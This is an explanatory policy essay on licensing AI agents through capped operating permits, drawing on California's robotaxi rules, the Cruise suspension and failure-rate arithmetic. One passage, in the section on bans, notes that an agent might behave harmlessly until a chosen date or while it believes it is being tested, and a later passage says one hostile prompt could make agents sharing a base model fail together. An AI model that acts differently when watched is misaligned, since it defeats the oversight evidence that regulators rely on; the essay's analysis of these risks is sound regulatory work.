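# Conditional operating permits with capacity caps as a model for licensing AI agents

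## What a capped permit is and what a cap can do

A capped permit, or conditional operating permit with a capacity cap, is a licence that lets a company run a risky technology in public up to a set amount. The regulator can widen, narrow or withdraw it as evidence comes in. California has regulated driverless taxis in roughly this way since 2018, and drones, new banks and trading software face similar limits. Some researchers now want comparable limits for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction, such as buying goods, writing to databases or running code. Whether the idea would work for AI agents depends partly on what a cap can do, and much of that can be calculated.

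### The parts of a permit

A capped permit sets a maximum on something that can be counted. For a taxi company this is vehicles on the road, for a new bank it is deposits held, and for an AI agent it could be actions or finished tasks per day. The cap is a rough proxy for exposure, the amount of operation in which harm could occur. For example, thirty taxis that run all night have more exposure than sixty that run for an hour.

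Operating limits accompany the cap and fix the places, hours, weather and types of task. Specialists in driverless cars call these limits the "operational design domain". Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared ten jurisdictions in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* and found that American practice varies a good deal. A developer in Pennsylvania defines its own domain and has to apply again to widen it. Texas sets no domain. The District of Columbia confines the cars to mapped zones and still requires a human safety driver behind the wheel.

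The holder also owes the regulator reports, which should cover how much the agent operated as well as its failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits AI developers' published safety results and shows that a developer that reports a 0% failure rate but omits the number of trials or its rounding rule has not ruled out failures.

A step-up is a decision to raise the cap or widen the operating limits. Ideally the regulator names the evidence for it in advance, such as a record of operation or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator can also restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. A restriction cuts part of what the permit allows and leaves the rest in force. For example, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's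 freeways in November 2026 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A suspension stops all permitted operation for a time. China suspended robotaxis for several months in 2026 (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Revocation ends the permit for good.

Many permits have no cap. Ahsan and colleagues put four of the jurisdictions they reviewed (California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia) in a permit group because they require review before operation and set conditions for changing, renewing and revoking permission. A regulator can add a numerical limit to a permit, as California did when it let the company Cruise run 30 driverless taxis at night in San Francisco.

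### Product approval, liability and bans

Most products reach the market through a single approval. An American carmaker certifies that a model meets federal safety standards, which test parts such as brakes under fixed conditions. Ahsan and colleagues argue that this suits driverless cars badly, because software updates keep changing how the car behaves after the approval. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, raise the more basic objection that testing a brake requires knowing the conditions in which it will work, whereas a driverless car has to recognise its own conditions, and nobody can list them all beforehand. For example, approving a delivery truck for a few fixed routes from an airport is different from approving the same truck, with the same software, to drive to any address in a city. They propose staged approval on the model of drug trials, from simulation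 and closed courses to closely monitored work on real roads, with a new review whenever the vehicle or its territory changes.

Ahsan and colleagues rate the permit model as the heaviest administrative burden on agencies of their three models, since officials must review applications beforehand and keep monitoring afterwards. A state without engineers on its staff may get little more from a permit than from a form the company fills in about itself.

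Liability, by contrast, lets a company operate freely and makes it pay if it injures someone. No official has to foresee the danger, but the victim has to prove a case, and Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, identifies difficulties at each step of the proof. The harm may be immaterial or spread over many people. Several firms may have contributed to the system, and the injured person may not even know that an agent was involved. It is also hard to show that reasonable care would have prevented an action that nobody predicted. Interface would keep liability and shift it towards developers as agents become more independent. A capped permit can complement liability by limiting how much can go wrong before a court hears the first claim.

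If a single failure would be intolerable, a ban is the natural choice, because no cap above zero would help. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) reports the view of Cohen and colleagues that developers should never build agents that can plan over long periods far better than people can. Osogami's own proposal is closer to a capped permit. It limits how many consecutive steps an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that runs of up to T−1 steps carry very low risk, the regulator may allow runs of T steps. Osogami also points out that an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date, or for as long as it believes it is being tested, in which case a good record over short runs would prove little about longer ones.

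### Why agents

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes an agent as a system that takes a fairly general instruction, makes its own plan and carries it out with tools, for instance by sending an email or executing a contract. To illustrate the ambition for such agents, Hadfield cites a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, given a single instruction. The agents at issue run on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available.

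AI agents are compared with driverless cars because both act in open surroundings without a person approving each move, change with software updates, and exist in many near-identical copies. Several proposals borrow directly from this comparison. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the term "operational design domain" to agents and argues that a domain should reflect what an institution permits as well as what the machine can physically do. The "Agent Operating Envelope" in *AI-GRACE* (2026) lists permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts and tools in scope, limits on use, how long the mandate lasts, and the conditions for revoking it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that it is inconsistent to require permission before deployment for other safety-critical technologies but not for AI systems. Hadfield starts from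 registration, with cars among the precedents, and adds a means of enforcement. If anyone who deals with an agent must first check that its registration is valid, revoking the registration cuts off most of the agent's economic value at once.

### The arithmetic of a cap

The harm to expect from a fleet on an ordinary day is a product of three numbers:

expected harm per day = units × use per unit × failure rate

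A thousand copies of an agent that each finish ten tasks a day complete 10,000 tasks. If ten tasks in every million end in a serious failure, the formula gives 0.1 failures a day, or one every ten days. A cap limits the number of copies or, if it counts tasks, the total number of tasks. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a finer breakdown, which multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that it leads to harm and by the severity of the harm. Other permit terms act on these factors. Human sign-off on large payments lowers the chance that a failure leads to harm, and a ceiling on the size of any payment lowers the severity of the harm.

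An agent's true failure rate is unknown, but a clean record can put a likely upper limit on it. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for n gives ln(0.05)/ln(1−p), which is about 3/p for small p. By the rule of three, one can therefore be 95% confident after n clean trials that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Excluding a rate of 10% takes 29 clean trials, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. The bound is weak with few trials, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, reports that a robot with 20 successes out of 20 may still fail 13.9% of the time.

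Suppose a regulator wants to be confident that an agent causes fewer than one serious failure per million tasks, which requires three million clean tasks. Suppose also that the agent actually fails at ten times the target rate, and that the regulator needs seven days to learn of a problem and act. The table compares two caps.

| | 10,000 tasks a day | 100,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete 3 million clean tasks | 300 days | 30 days |
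| Tasks during a 7-day reaction delay | 70,000 | 700,000 |
| Expected failures in that delay, at 10 per million | 0.7 | 7 |
| Average wait for the first failure, at 10 per million | 10 days | 1 day |

The lower cap prevents about six failures in the week it takes to respond, but it makes proving safety take ten times as long. The first failure happens under either cap, only later under the lower one. The expected number of failures before the regulator responds depends on the cap multiplied by the delay, so a regulator who could react within 17 hours might allow 100,000 tasks a day and still expect only 0.7 failures in that time. Quick reporting and a working stop control are therefore as useful as a low cap.

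Raising the cap in steps softens the trade-off. Thirty days without a failure at 10,000 tasks a day make 300,000 tasks, enough to put the failure rate below ten per million. If the regulator then raises the cap to 100,000 tasks a day, the worst rate still consistent with the record would mean about seven failures in one reaction delay. The remaining 2.7 million tasks take 27 days, so the whole proof takes 57 days instead of 300.

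Requiring a record with no failures can exclude agents that are better than the target. An agent that fails once in two million tasks, half the target rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing three million without a failure. A regulator who accepts one failure must require more tasks, roughly 4.7 million, to reach the same confidence.

The developer could hardly gather all this evidence before release if the failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses about a model tested on 100,000 independent prompts, one that it has a given harm rate and the other that it has half that rate. When the higher rate is below about 14 per million, even a perfect score reduces the odds in favour of that rate by less than half. Kaur concludes that assessments of such rare harms must rely on other kinds of evidence. Live operation under a cap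 is an obvious candidate because it supplies more trials than any test set.

The trials still have to be independent and resemble the work to come. London and Danks call a claim such as two million accident-free miles relatively uninformative because it leaves out where the car drove. Waymo's growth supports their point. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that kept meeting situations they were not prepared for as the service spread to 15 American cities. When a cap increase also widens the operating limits, the earlier trials count for less. Agents also face deliberate attacks, and their failure rate will not stay constant against an attacker who learns from each attempt.

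### What 275 million miles means for a fleet

The best-known use of this reasoning is for road deaths. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

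On the same assumptions, a fleet of 30 cars needs about 42 years and a fleet of 3,000 about five months. Both figures are too low, because real taxis stop to charge and to wait for passengers. A 30-car permit therefore cannot produce direct evidence about deaths in any practical time. Injuries are about seventy times more common, so around four million miles without one would be enough to test the injury rate, and 30 cars could cover that distance in about seven months. The first increases in the cap therefore have to rest on crash and injury data, together with a judgement that these predict deaths. Direct proof comes only with a large fleet, when the public is already bearing the risk, which at the human rate is about three deaths in 275 million miles.

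Kalra and Paddock's minimum mileage assumes a perfect record. They calculate that estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, or more than 13 years of driving even for the 3,000 cars. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe, and they call for regulations that adapt as the technology develops.

Some safety engineers object that the calculation treats the car as a complete unknown except for its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, argues that no company would put a car on the road without strong prior reasons to trust it, so road miles should add to that earlier confidence. The objection is fair, and it means that a developer with good prior evidence needs fewer road miles. But the post also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence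 after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

### When every copy fails at once

All of these calculations assume that failures are independent. They are invalid for correlated failures, in which one fault appears in many copies of a system at the same time.

The agent with ten failures per million tasks poses a different risk if all its failures come from a single shared fault that, on rare occasions, makes every running copy fail within the same hour. If each task lasts an hour and the work is spread evenly over the day, about 420 copies are running at any moment under a cap of 10,000 tasks a day, and about 4,200 under a cap of 100,000. The average under the lower cap is still 0.1 failures a day, as the formula gives, but the failures come about 420 at a time, roughly once every eleven years. The regulator's reaction time no longer affects the harm, because the damage is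 complete before anyone can respond. The harm depends instead on how many copies are running when the fault strikes.

The test of three million clean tasks also fails to screen out this agent. If failures were independent, an agent this bad would have practically no chance of passing. With the shared fault, it passes about 93% of the time under the lower cap and more than 99% of the time under the higher one. For a fault of this kind, which an outage or a date might set off, the effective sample size is the number of days the system has been running. The slower trial is therefore more informative because it covers more days, which reverses the earlier result. High volume still helps expose faults set off by rare inputs, so a careful regulator would require both a minimum period and a minimum number of tasks.

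Robotaxis have already failed together, during a power cut that darkened nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived all at once, creating a backlog that left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and the procedure had coped with smaller outages. A safeguard that worked for a small fleet had become a weakness in a large one, which is a reason to review safeguards at each step-up. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others and suggested that such jams are hard to clear when a company treats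 each vehicle as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block the roads in an earthquake or a fire.

A purer case occurred in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, some 80 to 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on main roads, and several human drivers rear-ended them. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the event to a lost connection with the company's cloud platform. Each car then stopped where it was, as its designers intended in an emergency. One passenger sat on an elevated road for almost two hours. A draft national standard that followed in June would require cars to handle a lost connection safely on their own. This requirement addresses the shared cause, whereas a cap could only have limited the number of stranded cars.

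Agents may be more likely than cars to fail together, since many of them run on a few models. When agents share a base model, a single hostile prompt or unusual case can make them all fail at once, a risk that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls "monoculture collapse". Mixing suppliers helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models are more similar to one another than to the correct answers, especially if they are larger or come from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents trading in simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from rival companies were more alike than two weak models from the same company. Its theory predicts that adding agents does not remove the shared part of the risk, though its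 experiments did not vary the number of agents.

Shared models affect what a regulator ought to count. If ten companies each hold a permit for 1,000 agents, and all of the agents run on one frontier model, a single fault in that model could affect all 10,000 agents even though every company is within its cap.

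## Cruise in San Francisco: from 30 cars at night to a full suspension

Cruise, which the carmaker General Motors (GM) controlled, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. It planned to run 30 cars, only at night. Fourteen months later California lifted almost all the limits on the service, and eleven weeks after that the state took the driverless cars off the road. This history is a useful test of capped permits, partly because the 30-car figure was less strict than it appeared.

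### Two agencies, two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads and approves its operating limits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the car may carry passengers and whether the company may charge them. A company must hold the matching DMV permit before it can apply to the CPUC. If the DMV suspends that permit, the company must immediately stop carrying passengers.

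San Francisco's transport agencies asked the CPUC to go further by adopting a "Street Safety" goal and convening a committee of experts to judge whether each applicant's cars drove more safely than a typical person. They pointed out that the federal government had no standard for driving software, so only the two state agencies could write one. The companies answered that the DMV already reviewed driving ability and that a second review would cause confusion. The commissioners sided with the companies in the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (D.20-11-046, 2020). However, the DMV's test relied heavily on the manufacturer. The technology had to be designed to obey traffic law, and the manufacturer had to have tested the cars and satisfied itself that they were safe. Neither condition required a comparison with human drivers.

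Los Angeles and San Francisco also asked for a "sandbox", in which a company could charge fares only where the local government agreed. The CPUC refused because it expected conflicting local rules and did not want to give each city a veto. San Francisco's agencies applied for a rehearing, but the CPUC denied it in its *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021), so the city could only comment on later decisions about the cars.

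### The permit ladder

In May 2018, the CPUC's Decision D.18-05-043 created two pilot programmes in which companies could not charge fares. The commissioners banned fares so that passengers would notice that this was not ordinary transport and would report their experiences. In November 2020, D.20-11-046 added two programmes in which companies could charge.

| CPUC programme | Who is in control | Fares | DMV permit required |
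|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot (2018) | Test operator in the car | No | Testing |
| Driverless Pilot (2018) | Remote operator | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered Deployment (2020) | Safety driver in the car | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless Deployment (2020) | Nobody in the driver's seat | Yes | Deployment |

The programmes differ in who is in the car and who pays. None caps the number of vehicles, and applicants need little evidence to enter the last one. They must attest that at least one representative car has operated on California roads for 30 days since the company received its DMV deployment permit. A car that drove nonstop for 30 days at 25 miles per hour would cover 18,000 miles, less than half a percent of the four million injury-free miles needed to test a fleet against the human injury rate.

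The CPUC also opened the highest permit level before any company had entered the middle one, the Driverless Pilot. By November 2020 seven companies had joined the Drivered Pilot and driven more than 600,000 miles, but the CPUC had issued no permits for the Driverless Pilot. In 2021 the CPUC announced that Cruise had become the first company to enter the Driverless Pilot.

Two other requirements were meant to compensate. An applicant for driverless service has to publish a Passenger Safety Plan explaining how it will protect riders, and anyone may comment on the plan. It also has to send the CPUC quarterly reports with two dozen items for each trip, including the car's identification number and the neighbourhoods where the ride began and ended. The reports give complaints and safety incidents only as totals, in categories that the CPUC's staff had yet to define. The CPUC set four goals for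 the programmes, the first being to protect passenger safety, but declined to set targets for them until the industry was more mature.

### Cruise's 2022 permit

On 2 June 2022 Cruise received the state's first Driverless Deployment permit. The service was to use 30 electric cars on selected surface streets in San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour. The CPUC barred the cars from operating in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow. The permitted area excluded the dense downtown core, and the cars had to avoid active railway crossings and lanes shared with light rail.

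Cruise proposed these limits itself. In November 2021 it applied to run a service that matched the operating limits the DMV had already approved, with a fleet of "up to 30" cars. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) approved the service as proposed and cited light night traffic and low speeds as reasons to think the risk was limited.

The CPUC did make the operating limits harder to change. Cruise could not expand its hours, area, road types, speeds or weather conditions until staff had approved an updated safety plan. Cruise and several supporters objected that this was a new requirement, but the CPUC replied that it was only spelling out an existing one.

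The number of cars had no such protection. San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles asked the CPUC to make Cruise file a request before it operated more than 30 cars. The CPUC agreed that scale mattered to safety but pointed out that the 2020 decision did not require a filing to add vehicles. It accepted Cruise's promise to discuss such changes with staff. None of the seven orders at the end of the resolution mentions the number 30, which described the company's plan and barely qualifies as a cap.

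CPUC staff wrote that they did not have enough data to describe the net effect of driverless cars on safety. All companies together had driven fewer than two million miles in the passenger pilots, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance asked the CPUC to wait for more data. The CPUC answered that its rules did not require a minimum number of miles for approval.

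### The vote to lift the limits

In December 2022, six months into the permit, Cruise applied to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 miles per hour. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144*, Waymo applied the same month to begin paid driverless service in the city and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved both applications by three votes to one. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) placed no further limit on Cruise's hours, territory or fleet size.

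The vote changed less on the street than the headlines implied. The CPUC (2023) explained that day that both companies could already carry passengers without a driver anywhere in San Francisco at any time, as long as the rides were free. Cruise's night-time limits applied only to paid driverless rides.

Fares still matter because they can cover the cost of a larger fleet. In the 2020 proceedings, taxi drivers warned that companies allowed to charge fares would deploy large numbers of cars before anyone understood the effects.

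#### San Francisco's case for growth in stages

The city wanted Cruise's cars to improve before the company added more of them. It asked the CPUC to create readiness measures and to publish each company's results for at least 30 days before any expansion. It also asked the CPUC to keep paid driverless service out of downtown and away from peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in specified increments. The California Transit Association favoured approving service area, hours and fleet size in steps.

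The city's evidence concerned blocked streets more than crashes. Callers to 911 reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and December 2022, most of them involving Cruise. One Cruise car obstructed a fire engine on its way to a three-alarm fire, and another drove over a hose in use at a fire.

The numbers had grown by the time the CPUC held a hearing on 7 August 2023, three days before the vote. According to *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, brought 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with firefighters, including by blocking fire station doors and driving into emergency scenes. The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023, and the count had risen sharply since March. Both totals cover all driverless cars, so Cruise was responsible for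 only part of them.

At the hearing, Cruise reported that it had sent staff to retrieve a stopped car 177 times, with an average response time of 14 minutes. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later described such events as a 15-minute traffic delay weighed against a large public benefit. Nicholson had testified that a fire can double in size in one minute. Firefighters who needed a car moved had to call the company or talk to its remote staff through the car's window, and most do not carry phones on emergency calls. The city added that Cruise's count left out the many cases in which remote staff eventually moved the car.

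#### Why the CPUC refused

Some of the CPUC's reasons were procedural. Under its rules, an objection to one company's application could not reopen the 2020 decision, and that decision did not require companies to expand in a set order or meet a performance standard. Cruise had to submit a complete and reasonable safety plan, and the CPUC thought it had. The CPUC also refused to narrow the operating limits the DMV had approved or to cap the fleet, because judging driving ability was the DMV's job.

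The CPUC then dismissed the city's reports as anecdotes that were not robust enough to change its conclusions. This was the weakest part of its case. The CPUC had no systematic count of blocked streets because its own reporting rules had never required one. It had begun to rewrite those rules in May 2023 and could have waited for the results. Instead, it approved the expansion and kept the power to modify, suspend or revoke the permit later.

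The city also estimated that Cruise's cars had injured people far more often than the average driver does, based on four injury crashes in six months and about 790,000 miles. The CPUC objected that the comparison had too much statistical error because it covered so few miles, and that the national average mixes city streets with other kinds of road. Chance alone does not explain the city's figure well. At the national rate of about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, 790,000 miles of driving would produce 0.6 injuries on average, and four or more only about one time in 280.

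The CPUC's better objection concerned the circumstances of the four crashes. Three of the cars had a safety driver on board, and one of those drivers had already taken the wheel. In three of the crashes, another road user ran into the back of the Cruise car. If only the one crash in driverless mode counts, the record is unremarkable, since an average driver would have about a 46% chance of causing or suffering at least one injury over that distance.

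The same lack of data undermined the CPUC's view that Cruise had a good safety record. The CPUC relied on five collisions without injury since June 2022, but that count covered only operation under the Driverless Deployment permit. An appendix to the same resolution describes a June 2022 crash involving a Cruise car in driverless mode, after which people in both vehicles received treatment for injuries they described as minor. The car was presumably running under another Cruise permit. Cruise held several permits at once for similar cars, so the record for one permit could look better than the record for the whole fleet.

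Because there was no agreed standard, the data both sides cited could not settle the question, and the rules favoured approval. If the 2020 decision had set a requirement for expansion, such as a maximum rate of blocked emergency vehicles, regulators could have judged Cruise's record against it. Instead, the 14 months of limited operation had no bearing on the legal test.

### Fifty cars by day and 150 by night

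On 16 August the city asked the CPUC to pause the expansion. The next day a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire engine responding to an emergency with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. On 18 August the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated recent incidents. Cruise had been running about 100 driverless cars by day and 300 by night, and agreed to run at most 50 by day and 150 by night.

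This was the first firm number in the case, and it depended on Cruise's consent. The DMV's rules allowed it to suspend or revoke a permit, but it gained explicit power to restrict part of one only in 2026. In practice, in 2023 it could either ask for a smaller fleet or stop the service altogether. The threat of suspension presumably helped persuade Cruise, and an agreement took effect faster than a contested order would have. But the informal deal included no published test for when the fleet could grow again.

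The outcome was odd, given how the two agencies divided their powers. Eight days earlier the CPUC, which could modify permits, had declined to limit the fleet's size because driving safety was the DMV's responsibility. The DMV then secured a limit through a request. The reduced night fleet was still five times the size of the one Cruise had described in 2022.

San Francisco applied for a rehearing on 11 September. It argued that the CPUC's procedure was too informal to gather proper evidence, and that the CPUC had failed in its legal duty to protect the public and skipped the environmental review that state law requires. In its resolution, the CPUC had already called the environmental effects too speculative to review and written that "we need the data this step will generate". That is a reasonable argument for letting a service operate, but a smaller step would also have generated data,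 if more slowly.

### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near 5th and Market Streets in downtown San Francisco and left the scene. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

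A human driver caused the first collision, and few drivers could have avoided the second. The DMV objected to the Cruise car moving again afterward, which it concluded had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. It also concluded that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a person.

#### Would the old limits have prevented it?

The crash happened half an hour before the 2022 service would have started for the night, and outside the area it covered, so the original permit would not have allowed a paid driverless ride there. But even before the August vote, Cruise could have sent a driverless car to the same corner at the same time on a free ride. The vote therefore did not introduce driverless cars to that street, though it may have increased their number.

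Fewer cars would have made the crash less likely on any given day. The table shows the most each fleet could operate, assuming every car runs without a break and night lasts from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The last column covers the 22 days from the crash to the suspension, when the other cars still had the same software.

| Fleet | Car-hours per day | Car-hours in 22 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cars at night (2022 plan) | 240 | 5,280 |
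| 50 by day, 150 by night (agreed cut) | 2,000 | 44,000 |
| 100 by day, 300 by night (before the cut) | 4,000 | 88,000 |

If such crashes occur at a constant rate per hour of driving, a fleet of 30 cars at night would take about eight times as long to have its first as the fleet under the agreed cut. The true gap in risk was probably wider, since pedestrians are rarer at 3 a.m. than at 9:30 p.m. But the smaller fleet would only have delayed such a crash, because every Cruise car would have tried to pull over in the same circumstances.

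The cut to 50 and 150 cars did not prevent the crash either, although it halved the number of cars that could have been involved. A safety driver would probably have helped more, because the driver would very likely have noticed the impact and kept the car still. The most useful limit in this case was therefore the safety driver requirement from an earlier permit stage, which Cruise had already moved past before the vote.

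The city had warned about blocked streets and fire scenes, and nobody had raised the possibility that a car would drag someone. But the accident resembled many of the incidents the city had reported, in which a car that drove acceptably in normal traffic did the wrong thing after something unusual happened around it. The CPUC had written that minor incidents and near misses might be early warnings of serious ones, but it had no measure of them that could delay a step-up.

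### The suspension

Officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise's representatives on 3 October, the day after the crash. According to the DMV, Cruise showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the complete video and received it on 13 October.

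Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole recording to regulators but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. The employees had known about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, but had not mentioned it because they expected the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive.

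On 24 October the DMV suspended both Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, effective immediately and with no end date. The order on the deployment permit cites two grounds, that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that the omission had hindered its ability to judge the cars effectively and in time. The second ground matters for capped permits more widely, because a regulator that plans to learn from a small fleet depends on the company to report what the fleet did. Cruise's permitted fleet could have driven another 20,000 car-hours in the ten days between the meeting and the arrival of the full video.

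Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the suspension. The DMV would have to hold the hearing within 21 days, but a request would not pause the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated in breach of the order. The company could regain its permits by showing that it had corrected the faults. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, a person ready to take over. In effect, the DMV returned the company to the lowest permit level, where it could still work on its software.

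Under the 2020 rule, the suspension also ended Cruise's driverless passenger service, so the CPUC did not need to vote again. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the decision and repeated the city's call for the CPUC to reverse the unlimited expansion.

Two days after the order, Cruise also stopped all its driverless cars outside California, though no regulator there had required it. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Because the cars shared a fault, one crash was evidence about the entire fleet, and one software update could fix every car.

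### Penalties and the end of the service

The CPUC opened its own case over what Cruise had told it about the crash, and in June 2024 it approved a settlement with a penalty of $112,500. In September Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration because its first crash reports had left out the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000.

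These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits cost far more. Cruise's driverless cars earned nothing while the company replaced much of its leadership, cut about a quarter of its staff and slowly returned to supervised driving in a few cities. For a company of this size, the power to withdraw permits was a much stronger deterrent than the fines.

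In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the work into driver assistance for its own cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition, so the suspension was one cause among several. The DMV never had to revoke Cruise's driverless permits, because the company gave up before they were reinstated. Waymo, which had received the same permission to expand in the same vote, kept its permits and continued to grow.

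## Waymo and California's 2026 rules: restricting part of a permit

During the Cruise affair, the DMV could either ask a company to shrink its fleet or suspend the company's permit, and it did both within ten weeks. On 28 April 2026 it adopted rules that also let it withdraw one part of a company's permission, such as freeway or night driving, and leave the rest in force. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, but they continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

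### Test miles and the safety case

Article 3.7 of the state's regulations covers testing, and Article 3.8 covers deployment, which includes commercial uses such as charging for rides or selling the cars. According to the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. The mileage figures below come from the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the text of Article 3.8.

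| Vehicle | Test miles before a first deployment permit | Test miles before widening the operating limits |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 in each phase | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 in each phase | 250,000 |

Heavy trucks are new to the scheme because California previously barred driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads. A truck company may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase outside California if it submits the reports that California requires.

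If a fault never appears in 50,000 miles, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in 17,000 miles. That distance is enough to expose a car that often brakes hard or gets stuck, but it reveals little about injuries. A car that injured people at ten times the national average rate would still have about a 68% chance of covering 50,000 miles without hurting anyone. The rules also set no pass mark. The company reports its mileage and, for the previous year, its collisions, hard braking and any cases of a driverless car getting stuck, and the DMV evaluates them at its own discretion.

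The company must also describe its safety case, covering the hardware and software, the risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may consult outside experts on it. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV explained that it asks for a description rather than all the underlying evidence because that evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. It also declined to prescribe a standard, since no single one exists for driving software, and instead lets each company say which standards and methods it used. This gives officials less to read, but they will find an outline of an argument much harder to check than the evidence itself.

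The DMV approves an application if the cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" fits the Cruise crash of October 2023, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian it had already hit. Like the 2020 test, this one does not require a comparison with human drivers.

### Fleets can grow without approval

Once a company has a deployment permit, it must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

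- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the permitted one
- a new area
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as fog or wet roads
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours

Each application costs $3,275 and requires an updated safety case and the extra test miles listed in the table. The company cannot make the change until the DMV approves it.

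The list does not include fleet size. A company with permission to serve San Francisco could go from 100 cars to 1,000 without asking the DMV, and the CPUC's 2020 decision does not require a filing for extra vehicles either. The company must tell local governments which roads its cars will use, on which days and at what times, but it does not have to say how many cars to expect. California's ordinary deployment permit therefore has operating limits but no cap. Testing permits last two years, while a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

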